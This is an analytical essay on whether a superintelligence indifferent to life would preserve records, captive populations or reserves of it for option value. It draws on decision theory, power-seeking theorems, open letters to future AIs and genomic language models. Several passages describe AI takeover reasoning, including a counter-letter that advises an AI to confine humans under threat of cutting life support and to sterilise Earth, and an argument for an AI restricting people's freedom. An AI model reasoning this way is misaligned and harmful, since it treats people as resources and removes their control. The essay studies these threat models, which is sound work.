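# Whether a superintelligence would preserve life, in an archive or a zoo, because it is useful

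## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. None exists, though the mathematician Irving Good wrote about an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965. Many people who have since tried to predict how one would behave expect that, if its goals left out human welfare, it would take the living world apart for its matter and energy. A smaller number of writers, mostly on blogs and internet forums, have replied that even such a machine would have a reason to preserve life, because life would be useful to it.

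The claim is that an agent that cares nothing for life may still keep samples, records or living specimens of what it dismantles, because it cannot know in advance what it will later need. A forest or a human society took a very long time to form, has a great deal of detailed structure, and may be impossible to remake. Keeping it in some form leaves later uses open, a benefit economists call option value. The agent needs no kindness or sense of beauty to reason this way, so if the claim is right, some part of life might survive even if we completely fail to make AI care about us.

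### The paperclip maximizer and the forest

The standard example of an AI that doesn't care about life is one that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), links the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, around 2003. According to the entry, the example was meant to show people giving an AI some other goal and its internal processes settling on something arbitrary, though many readers have taken it as a story about an AI that somebody told to make paperclips. Either version works here, because only the goal the AI ends up with matters. Suppose this AI wants to use a valley where a forest is growing.

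Saying that the machine "wants" paperclips need not mean that it feels anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, allows that words like "goals", "fears" and "beliefs" may all be metaphors. On this view, an agent that can carry out complex plans for an objective will act as if it had these states, which is enough for arguments about its conduct.

The usual model of such an agent comes from economics. The agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and a set of probabilities, which express its beliefs. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where each outcome o contributes its utility multiplied by its probability given the action a. For the paperclip AI, U(o) is the number of paperclips in o. The forest has no term of its own in that sum. It can affect the total only by making outcomes with many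 paperclips more or less likely.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, gave a reason to expect a real machine to fit this model. He defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better. Inconsistent preferences make such a system waste resources. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that could inspect itself would find and fix such inconsistencies, and Omohundro argued that a system with none left must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe how self-improvement might produce an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

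Both steps are open to dispute, and Salib argues that an AI would not want to improve itself. But the claim about preservation requires only that some very capable agent comes to exist, by whatever route, and weighs how well its actions will serve its goal, so it does not depend on either step.

Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used this distinction to state two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is only about what is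 possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. But it does mean we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value living things for their own sake.

The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals because these help with so many final goals in so many situations. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom found misleading because people do useful things, such as filling in tax returns, without having a drive to do them. Bostrom's list of subgoals includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Under cognition, he adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information.

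These convergent goals give the paperclip AI a reason to cut down the forest for fuel, raw material and building land, but also a reason to find out what is in it. People who expect the AI to preserve life think its reason to study the forest will sometimes keep it from cutting the forest down.

### Archive, zoo and reserve

"Preserve" can mean at least three very different outcomes. The AI might keep an archive of stored data or inert samples, such as gene sequences, frozen seeds or brain scans, from which someone could study a living system or perhaps rebuild it. It might keep a zoo, a small living population under its control. A simulated population also counts as a zoo, so a brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour) belongs to an archive while it is in storage and to a zoo once it runs. Or the AI might leave a reserve, an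 ecosystem or a society that continues with little interference.

An argument for keeping an archive of living things is not an argument for keeping them alive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips by clearing a forest. Sampling and sequencing everything in it first would use resources equivalent to 1 tonne, but there is a one in a hundred chance that something in the record will later add 500 tonnes to output, an expected gain of 5. Sampling and then clearing has an expected yield of 1,000 − 1 + 5 = 1,004 tonnes, which is more than clearing immediately would produce. So the AI keeps an archive and clears the forest.

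Now suppose it also considers a zoo on one hundredth of the land, which means giving up another 10 tonnes. The record already provides the 5 tonnes of expected gain, so the zoo is worthwhile only if the knowledge available from a living remnant but not from the record is worth more than 10 tonnes. A reserve covering the whole valley means giving up the entire 1,000. Even if we credit the reserve with everything the archive would have yielded, the living forest would have to be worth another 999 tonnes for leaving it alone to match sampling and clearing.

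Other numbers would give other answers, and a machine with a great deal of land elsewhere might place very little value on this valley. But each grade of preservation is harder to justify than the last and needs a new premise. The case for a zoo requires that living things hold something a record lacks. The case for a reserve also requires that a small managed population would lack it.

People often have different grades of preservation in mind without noticing. Two people may agree that an unaligned AI "might not kill everyone" when one is picturing brain scans on a hard drive and the other is picturing ordinary life on Earth with some surveillance. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, encountered this in the discussion of his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He agreed that an AI might plausibly save our brain states and sell them to aliens, but said the people who asked him the title's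 question wanted to know why it wouldn't leave us alone, trade with us, or care about us in particular. An archive would not give them the reserve they were hoping for.

### From 2007 to the present

Omohundro supplied much of the reasoning behind the claim but did not make the claim himself. In a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, and in a paper posted that October, he derived four drives from the need for resources: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. In a follow-up, Omohundro (2008) warned that, unless its builders took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

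Omohundro's talk contains a rule for deciding which of its own memories a system should keep, and the abstract of his paper lists memories among the things that efficiency governs. He doesn't mention biodiversity in either place, or what happens to the things a system takes apart for their resources. But he discusses the acquisition drive in full, and the abstract connects it with "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". A reader in 2007 could just as easily have drawn the opposite conclusion about the forest.

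The claim appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. Fox and Shulman (2010) had argued in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that greater intelligence need not make a machine kinder, and somebody posted a two-sentence reply titled *The value of preserving reality*. The reply starts from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns which situations bring more of it. The poster had in mind a simple version in which the reward is somewhere in the environment and the system does not know beforehand where. Such a system, the poster argued, should not be "too hasty with the environment", because it might destroy something more rewarding than anything it has found so far. It would be especially unlikely to replace complex things such as humans with computer chips "without first analyzing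 them".

In the comments, the poster argued that an agent of this kind can only guess at the reward of a situation it has never seen, by extending the simplest pattern that fits its experience. The poster thought this uncertainty left more room for benevolence than Fox and Shulman had allowed. Another reader objected that a very powerful AI might survey the human race atom by atom and then replace it. The poster replied that they had not meant to rule out atrocities. They considered scanning people and keeping the scan in a databank to be a sort of freezing, possibly a very weak one, depending on how much of what matters to us survived, whereas computing some statistics and throwing the rest away would be killing.

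As written, the post gives the paperclip AI little reason to preserve the forest. The AI has no doubt about what is valuable, since it values only paperclips and the trees contain none. It could still be uncertain about means, because it may not know whether the forest will one day help it make paperclips. But preserving the forest for that reason is a different and weaker argument, since something else can usually replace a thing that might be useful, but not a thing that might matter for its own sake. An archive would also satisfy the condition in the post's last clause. Once the AI has finished its analysis, nothing in those two sentences gives it a reason to keep the humans.

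Over the next two years or so, the idea came up repeatedly on the same forum. *Wanted*, a post by someone compiling responses to the risks of AI, asked readers for arguments that AIs "will need us", rather than arguments that they would gain by trading with us, and described that part of the collection as nearly empty. One commenter thought that a broad range of superintelligences, even one that wanted only gold atoms, would preserve their history and simulate it, partly to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. He did not claim this of all superintelligences, or even of 99% of the likely ones. Another reader asked why this required living humans, when a single generation would surely yield enough data. The reply was that the study might take billions of years.

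In a separate exchange, a commenter predicted that humans would survive mostly in history books and museums. He then explained that by "museum" he meant something like Jurassic Park and, further in the future, something like *The Matrix*, so he was predicting a zoo, although it had sounded like an archive.

Starting in 2017, some writers addressed the argument to future AIs in open letters. One, *Message to Any Future AI*, tries to persuade a paperclip maximizer that preserving human lives is in its interest. Another, *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), asks future AIs to be "nice" to Earth-based life.

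The fullest statement about nature, as opposed to people, came from outside these circles, in a 2018 post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?* The post argues that a thing is generally worth more to whoever can do more with it, as oil became far more valuable once people learned to run engines on it. Data should then be worth more to a more intelligent agent, and an ecosystem contains a vast amount of data in its DNA, the way DNA builds cells and bodies, and the interactions between species. A superintelligence might mine this data for chemistry, or for lessons about complex systems that would help it redesign itself. Even if it had no present use for the data, it would see that it might find one later, and so would have no reason to destroy the data needlessly.

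The post's only stated assumption is that the AIs would be extremely smart, but its argument also depends heavily on the word "needlessly", because an AI that wanted the valley for something else would have a need to destroy the jungle. Since the argument is about data, it most directly supports keeping a very thorough archive. It supports keeping the jungle itself only if recording the jungle's data is harder than leaving it in place.

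Yudkowsky and Soares took up the human version in 2025 in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a reply to readers on the website for their book of that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it very unlikely that an AI would care specifically about preserving its history and about keeping humans alive for that purpose. But they cannot rule out that it would keep records of us, as brains "in amber" or as a file of how our atoms were arranged, or that it would occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting. They therefore allow for an archive, and conceivably a zoo, but don't regard either as a happy ending.

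Others who are more optimistic about human survival than Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly stopped arguing that AIs would keep humans because they are useful. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post, estimates that if AIs take over, the chance of literal human extinction is around 25%, and it puts the expected death toll at about half of the people alive at the time. It gives two reasons why AIs with all the power might keep humans alive. The AIs might care about us a little, or someone else might pay them to do it.

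## Why would a machine that cares nothing for life keep any of it?

The paperclip AI's only reason to keep the forest is that something in it might raise output later, and the AI doesn't yet know whether it will. Philosophers and economists have studied decisions like this since at least the 1930s. Their results let us work out fairly exactly when an agent should investigate before acting, and when it should preserve something so that it can investigate later.

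### When it pays to look first

Irving Good, who wrote about the "ultra-intelligent machine", showed in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by making an observation before it chooses how to act, provided that observing uses up nothing it values and leaves it the same acts to choose from. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

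Write *a* for an act, *s* for a possible state of the world and *e* for a possible result of the observation. An agent that chooses without looking can expect

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

An agent that looks first can expect

V₁ = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s).

In the first formula the agent picks one act for all cases, while in the second it picks the best act for each possible result. V₁ can't be smaller than V₀, because an agent that has looked can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, which on average gives it V₀. The value of information is V₁ − V₀. *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997) shows that looking is strictly better if and only if at least one possible result could change the agent's choice. An AI that would clear the forest in the same way whatever it found would gain nothing by looking.

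Most of this section uses an example with invented numbers. In it, clearing a forest now yields 100 units of output. There is a 1% chance that the forest holds something, perhaps an unknown chemical process, that would add another 1,000 units if the AI went after it. Going after it when it isn't there wastes 50. If the AI doesn't know whether the thing is there, going after it and then clearing the forest yields an expected 0.01 × 1,100 + 0.99 × 50 = 60.5 units. Clearing at once yields 100, so the AI does that. If it could first find out for free whether the thing was there, it would expect 0.01 × 1,100 + 0.99 × 100 = 110, so the information is worth 10 units.

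Good's result holds only if making the observation takes no time, effort or resources and doesn't affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. The agent must also have precise probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence), and be certain that it will do so. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls the general conclusion "clearly false".

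Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case in which even a paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips to stay ignorant. Somebody has analysed the AI's program and predicted, without error, whether it will hand over one paperclip tomorrow. If the prediction was yes, the AI has already received 100 paperclips. It can hear the prediction for free, or give up 90 paperclips today to avoid hearing it. Gallow supposes that the AI picks whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had picked. The AI knows that if it hears the prediction, it will see no point in handing over the paperclip. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the AI will end up with nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand over the paperclip and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so it gives up the 90.

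I doubt that cases like this weaken the argument about forests much, since a forest doesn't predict what the AI will do and reward it in advance. But the simplest condition, that looking uses no resources, does fail. Looking at a forest takes time and equipment, and the AI isn't making paperclips there while it looks.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Good's agent has the same options after it gathers information as before, but an agent that clears a forest can't later choose to keep it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices like this in 1974, with the development of natural areas in mind, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

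The argument needs two periods, with the AI learning something in between. Suppose the AI could clear a forest for a factory that would produce 50 in the second period. By then it will know whether the standing forest is worth 90 to it or nothing, but for now it considers these equally likely. The forest's average value is 45, so an AI that compares only averages will build immediately. But if it leaves the forest alone until it knows, half the time it keeps something worth 90 and half the time it builds the factory and gets 50, for an average of 70. The AI should wait unless the factory would produce more than 20 in the first period.

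Arrow and Fisher called this extra 20 a quasi-option value, which many later writers shorten to option value. It exists because a planner who keeps a forest can still replace it with a factory later, but can't undo the replacement. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often. Neither result requires the planner to dislike risk, so both apply to a machine that cares only about paperclips.

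In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, irreversibility lowers the net benefit of an act but doesn't rule it out. The planner weighs the remaining benefit as usual. If the factory would make 30 in the first period, the AI in my example should build it, even though this destroys the forest. Delay can be irreversible too, since energy that nobody collects today is usually lost, and for an agent with very large plans this may be the greater loss.

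### Waiting or recording

Suppose that studying the first forest properly means delaying the clearing, and that the delay cuts the later yield from 100 to 95. The AI still has a 1% chance of finding something worth 1,000, so waiting has an expected value of 95 + 10 = 105. Clearing immediately yields 100, so if these were the only two plans, the AI would do better to wait.

But the AI could also record the forest and then clear it straight away. Suppose recording it reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1 and captures 95% of any use the forest might have had. The expected gain from the record is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

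| Plan | Output from the land | Cost of recording | Expected gain from what it learns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now, no record | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait, study, then clear | 95 | 0 | 10 | 105 |
| Record, then clear | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 109.4 |

Recording is better than waiting unless the record is poor. If the record captures a share *c* of the use, recording gives 99.9 + 10*c*, which is less than the 105 from waiting only when *c* is less than 0.51. So the machine would still clear the forest even if the record missed almost half of what it could learn there.

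How complete a record must be to beat waiting depends on how much use the AI expects to get from the forest. If the chance of finding something were 10% instead of 1%, waiting would give 195 and recording 194.9, so even a record that captured 95% would narrowly lose. Waiting is better when the expected use that the record misses is worth more than the extra loss from delay. People who think the AI would spare the living forest therefore need to believe that the forest holds a great deal of value, that records are bad at capturing it, or that the AI would lose very little by waiting. Later sections discuss how good a record could be and how much the AI would lose by waiting.

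Option value can give the AI a reason to postpone clearing the forest, but it can't by itself give a reason never to clear it. The AI keeps the forest standing in order to find something out, and once it has found out, that reason is gone. It then clears the forest unless it has discovered a use that needs living trees and is worth more than the land.

### How much to remember

The table covers only whether the AI makes a record. In practice, the AI would also have to decide how much to keep and in how much detail. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro offered a rule for this that he called the resource balance principle.

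His example was the design of a human body. A larger heart pumps blood better and larger lungs take in more air, but they compete for space. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take it from the lungs. The designer can stop only when the last bit of space does as much good in one organ as in the other. In general, if an agent divides a fixed amount of a resource among several purposes, and *xᵢ* is the amount that goes to purpose *i*, the best division makes the marginal gain dU/dxᵢ the same for every purpose that gets anything. A purpose gets nothing if its first unit would bring in less than this common rate.

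Omohundro applied the principle to memory. For a rational agent, he said, the only purpose of a memory is to improve later decisions. If meeting a tiger taught an agent something that might one day save its life, the agent should give that memory all the space it needs. It should compress less important memories and merge even less important ones into a rough model, and it might forget the least useful altogether.

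A forest record would shrink in the same way. The first complete genome of a beetle species might be full of new information, but the thousandth would mostly repeat the others, so the AI would store only the differences, or perhaps only statistics about them. Whether it kept even these would depend on what else it could do with the storage. The record could therefore be anything from a nearly perfect copy of the forest to a short summary, and we can't tell which without knowing how useful the details are.

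Omohundro also remarked that an experience that will never recur is no help to a system. By this rule, the uniqueness of life on Earth counts against keeping a record of it, unless the AI could apply the lessons elsewhere, even though people often give uniqueness as a reason for an AI to keep life. But deleting a record is irreversible, so an agent that can't tell which memories it will need should add some option value to each of them. Where storage takes very few resources, this might be enough to save a lot of detail.

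The same principle applies to land. The AI would leave a hectare as living forest if what it could learn there was worth more to it than what a factory there would produce, and it would keep more hectares until the next one was worth more as a factory. The first few hectares probably contain much of what there is to learn, so I would expect the AI to keep a zoo rather than a reserve, if it kept living things at all. It may simulate them instead, since a simulated forest needs no land except what its computers stand on. In the same talk, Omohundro described a "tremendous economic pressure to convert things from being physical to being virtual", a trend he said he didn't cherish.

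### Would most agents keep their options open?

All of this assumed the AI wants paperclips. We don't know what a real superintelligence would want, so several researchers have asked whether agents with most possible goals would tend to keep their options open. If so, that might look like general support for the view that an AI would hesitate to destroy things.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known formal argument in 2021. Their agent moves forever through a finite set of states, collects a reward that depends on its current state, and values later rewards less than earlier ones. To define what "most" goals would lead it to do, they take a set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. Suppose the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If we shuffle four different rewards among these states, the highest ends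 up on the right three times out of four. Most goals therefore favour going right, where the agent has more choices left. The result interested people worried about AI because being switched off is like going left.

The result depends on narrow assumptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that theorems of this kind assume a particular form of final goal, a sum of discounted rewards over time, and also assume a good deal about the agent's situation. Gallow objects that many of these theorems allow the agent to care about where it ends up but not about how it got there.

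Gallow makes different assumptions. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. We don't expect her to like any possible world more than another, strong likes are as probable as equally strong dislikes, and knowing how she feels about one world doesn't help us predict how she feels about the rest. Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a single choice, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

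The 50% chance this appears to give the forest is much better than most people expect, but it doesn't show whether an agent that doesn't care about forests would find one useful. Sia's desires are random, so she has an even chance of preferring worlds with forests, whereas the paperclip AI has no such preference.

When Sia makes a series of choices, she is biased, all else equal, towards choices that allow her more choices later. Gallow gives the example of a game in which she is offered one prize a day, which she can take or pass up, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, and she will choose sensibly among the others later, she takes the first only if she likes it more than each of the other nine. The chance of that is one in ten, so she will probably wait.

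Gallow cautions that a bias towards a choice doesn't make that choice likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. A bias towards having choices also isn't a bias towards safety. Suppose Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. If she settles on a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because most of the available plans begin with playing. Such an agent might well take similar risks with the forest.

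He does suggest, though, that a future without humanity might contain very few choices for Sia, because other thinking agents tend to force decisions on her. If so, an agent biased towards having more choices might do better with people around. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since it assumes Sia would welcome every decision that somebody forces on her.

Tarsney gives the most general version. His agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility. Its goals are random in the sense that no outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He measures power by the set of lotteries open to the agent, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. If one path leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely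 than not to take it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept a small risk of something bad to do so. Tarsney notes that free information fits this pattern, because an agent can do everything with the information that it could have done without it. This connects his result to Good's theorem.

Most real choices don't fit, because each act closes off something that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank all situations and still predict what random agents will probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. On the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others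 equally prefers the first path, where its chance of avoiding the hated outcome is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which path leaves an agent more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

Clearing the valley for the factory would give the AI the options that come with more metal and energy, while leaving it standing would keep the options that depend on a living forest. I think neither set contains the other, so we can't predict what the AI will do from a general tendency to keep options open. Recording the forest and then clearing it comes closest to keeping both sets, especially for an agent that could use the record to grow the forest again. Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the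 ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that power could presumably grow whatever forest it wanted, and would need this one only for information it hadn't copied.

In all three models, the options are the agent's own. Turner and colleagues count the states their agent can reach, Gallow counts Sia's later choices, and Tarsney counts the lotteries open to his agent. What a forest might become if left alone, or what people might decide to do with their lives, matters in these models only as something the agent could use.

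An AI may even have a reason to restrict people's freedom. Tarsney thinks it plausible that when agents want different things and won't give way, power is at least partly a contest, and an agent that seeks it will also try to take it from others. Power isn't always like this. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has complete power over the pizza. But people who were free to resist an AI would limit its options. If it wanted to keep them for later use and also keep its options open, it would have a reason to hold them where they couldn't interfere.

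### A letter to a superintelligence

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller posted an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, and put option value first among their reasons. They argue that an AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and may learn of a reason to want humans. It might be able to bring humans back after killing them, but this would probably take a lot of resources. They ask the AI whether it is sure that keeping humans alive would take even more. Chakrabarti's (2025) revision of the letter, the *Epistle to the Successor*, extends the argument from humanity to the whole biosphere.

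The comparison with resurrection is slightly unfair, because the AI must spend resources on keeping humans whether or not it ever needs them, but would spend resources on bringing them back only if it did. Suppose keeping them takes 10 units of resources, bringing them back takes 500, and there is a 1% chance that the AI will want them. If it kills them, the expected amount it spends on resurrection is 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, so it saves resources even though resurrection takes fifty times as much as preservation. The letter's argument works only if the resources needed to bring people back, multiplied by the chance of needing to, exceed those needed to keep them, or if there is something about the original people that the AI couldn't recreate.

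The letter suggests that trust is one such thing. Humans the AI brought back would have less reason to trust it than humans it had spared. That might matter if the AI wanted their willing cooperation, though an AI able to rebuild people could perhaps decide what they remembered.

Miller and his co-authors also ask the AI, if it is determined to kill everyone, to make sure first that it has the technical ability to bring them back. Chakrabarti keeps this request and asks for the ability to restore the Earth as it was. In both versions of the letter, then, an archive is the fallback if the AI will not keep a reserve.

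Chakrabarti says in a footnote that talk of "expected value" assumes the AI's values derive from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. I think this concedes too much, because an agent can maximise the expected number of paperclips without any interest in welfare. The argument from option value is meant to apply to such an agent.

One reader of the 2023 letter replied in the role of an AI that wanted only to make as many "squiggles" as possible. This AI partly accepted the argument and said it would probably keep humans "in some form" until it knew they weren't helpful, since keeping them would take comparatively few resources. But its top priority was working out its strategy, and it expected that it would eventually be able, in effect, to think of everything. Its uncertainty about whether humans were useful wouldn't protect them for long unless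 there was some more concrete reason why they were good for squiggles.

In a longer reply, written as a counter-letter, one writer took the AI's side. The writer complained that the original letter offered no mathematics for its claim about resurrection, and doubted the claim given what it takes to support nearly eight billion people. The writer accepted that an AI might want to keep some humans in case it discovered a use for them, but argued that a few thousand would be enough, just as a few thousand sloths would be enough to conserve the three-toed sloth.

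The counter-letter also argued that leaving people free was risky, because billions of humans on their own planet could build a rival AI. The author recommended keeping a small, genetically viable population in a space habitat, where the AI could cut off life support if they caused trouble. It could keep samples of other species there too. The author advised the AI to sterilise the Earth once it had taken everything of value, including the genetic novelty.

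## What could it learn from life and human history that it could not work out alone?

In the counter-letter, the AI collects the Earth's genetic novelty before sterilising the planet, so even a writer who took the machine's side thought living things had something worth taking. The forest example valued this at a 1% chance of 1,000 units, but left open what the AI would gain. People who expect an AI to preserve life have suggested evolved chemistry, clues about aliens, and the complexity of the living world. A superintelligence can also learn by thinking, running experiments and looking elsewhere, so life is useful to it only where these methods would teach it less or use more resources.

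### Evolved chemistry

A living cell builds complicated molecules in water, at ordinary temperatures, out of common materials, and then builds another cell. Evolution took roughly four billion years of trial and error to find these methods. Genomes record the methods that worked well enough to survive, and AI researchers have recently begun to find out how much a machine can learn from a great many genomes at once.

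One such system is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in February 2025. DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, and Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter, without labels for what any gene does. Mutations that kill their carriers are rare in living things, so a model trained on enough DNA will give a low probability to sequences containing them. To judge a mutation, researchers compute log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence). A strongly negative result suggests that the mutation is harmful.

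In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model trained on a collection of 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), viruses that infect bacteria, and eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The collection held only one human genome, but Evo 2 could still pick out many harmful human mutations because it had learned from other species which changes evolution tolerates. In one test, the team added a small classifier trained on laboratory measurements of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Given one single-letter change that disabled the gene's protein and one that didn't, the combined system would rank the disabling change as the more likely to do so about 94% of the time. Evo 2 also located the parts of genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which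 was not in its training data.

The mammoth result counts against keeping every species, since Evo 2 had already learned what it needed from other species. But it failed on a whole branch that was missing from its training data, the viruses that infect eukaryotes, which the team had left out for safety reasons. Its scores showed no correlation with how well the proteins of human viruses worked, and when the researchers asked it to complete such proteins, its success was close to random. A superintelligence might fill that gap by other means, but for a system of this kind, losing a whole branch of life does far more damage than losing a single species.

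These models can also design new biology. The peer-reviewed paper *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports DNA designs that controlled which stretches of a chromosome were physically accessible, and experiments confirmed the predicted patterns. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model could reproduce and attack the intended bacteria. The natural virus they resemble has only 11 genes, and the model needed extra training on thousands of its relatives. Bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions next to each other. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used this pattern by giving an earlier version of Evo the surroundings of a natural gene and having it write new genes that might do a similar job.

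In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) trained their largest model on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. The DNA came from a database of over 10 billion new genes from more than a million new species, many collected from the environment. This initial training included no human, laboratory or clinical data. Given only 30 letters of human DNA, the model designed enzymes to insert genes at that spot, and at each disease-related site the team tried, some of the enzymes worked. Of a small set of antibiotic molecules it designed, 97% showed activity. Basecamp Research, the company that built the database, led the work, and the results had not been peer reviewed.

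Such models seem to keep improving as they get more data, though ever more slowly. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which covers the same EDEN models, reports that performance followed a power law in data and model size, and that the data's quality and diversity mattered as much as size. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. If one such increase cut it by 20%, cutting it by another 20% would take ten times as much data again. Basecamp Research (2026) nonetheless announced a plan to sample more than 100 million further species. The company has an interest in saying that more diverse data helps, but its plan is some evidence that the people building these systems think there is more to learn from nature.

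In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested this more directly. They compared the predictions of 14 models, each trained on a different yearly snapshot of a protein database from 2011 to 2024, with laboratory results on mutations from over 200 experiments. New entries in the database increasingly resembled old ones. Accuracy rose in some years and fell in others, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. They found no sign that the models had reached a ceiling.

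For one enzyme, which lets bacteria resist penicillin-like drugs, the correlation between prediction and measurement rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. But a simple statistical model that also had the results of a single experiment on that enzyme scored about 0.6 whichever snapshot of the database it used. The comparison makes the experiment look more useful than it is, because the later experiments used to check it covered almost the same mutations. Even so, natural variety is most useful to an AI that doesn't yet know what to ask. An AI that already has a question about an enzyme may do better to make a few thousand mutants than to search the world's forests for the enzyme's relatives.

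All this learning came from sequences stored on computers, so it supports collecting data much more directly than keeping the organisms alive.

### One more species

An AI clearing land has to decide about particular forests and species, not life as a whole. Economists worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when some conservationists hoped drug companies would pay to protect rainforests as places to look for medicines.

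David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid published the best-known analysis in 1996. In their model, a company tests species one at a time until one of them yields the drug it wants. Each test costs *c*, each species has a probability *p* of success, and the drug is worth *R*. A second species that yields the same drug adds nothing. An extra species at the end of the queue therefore matters only if all *n* species ahead of it fail, and its value is

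(1 − p)ⁿ × (pR − c).

Suppose that the drug is worth 1,000, a test costs 1, and there are already 1,000 other species to try.

| Chance that a species works | Expected gain from one test | Chance that the other 1,000 all fail | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

If useful species are common, the company will almost certainly find one before it tests the last species. If they are rare, testing isn't worth the money. An extra species has noticeable value only in a narrow range between these cases. Using real figures and the probability most favourable to conservation, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid estimated that one more plant species was worth about $9,400. In western Ecuador, the most valuable area they considered, this came to only about $20 a hectare.

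Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that drug companies don't search at random, but use their knowledge of ecology and of which plant groups have been useful before to test the most promising species first. A promising species is valuable because it saves them many failed tests, even if others would eventually have worked. Rausser and Small's estimate for western Ecuador was about $9,000 a hectare. In 2006, Christopher Costello and Michael Ward found that most of the disagreement came from the numbers each side had used, rather than from the order of the search. They concluded that drug prospecting was unlikely to pay for much conservation.

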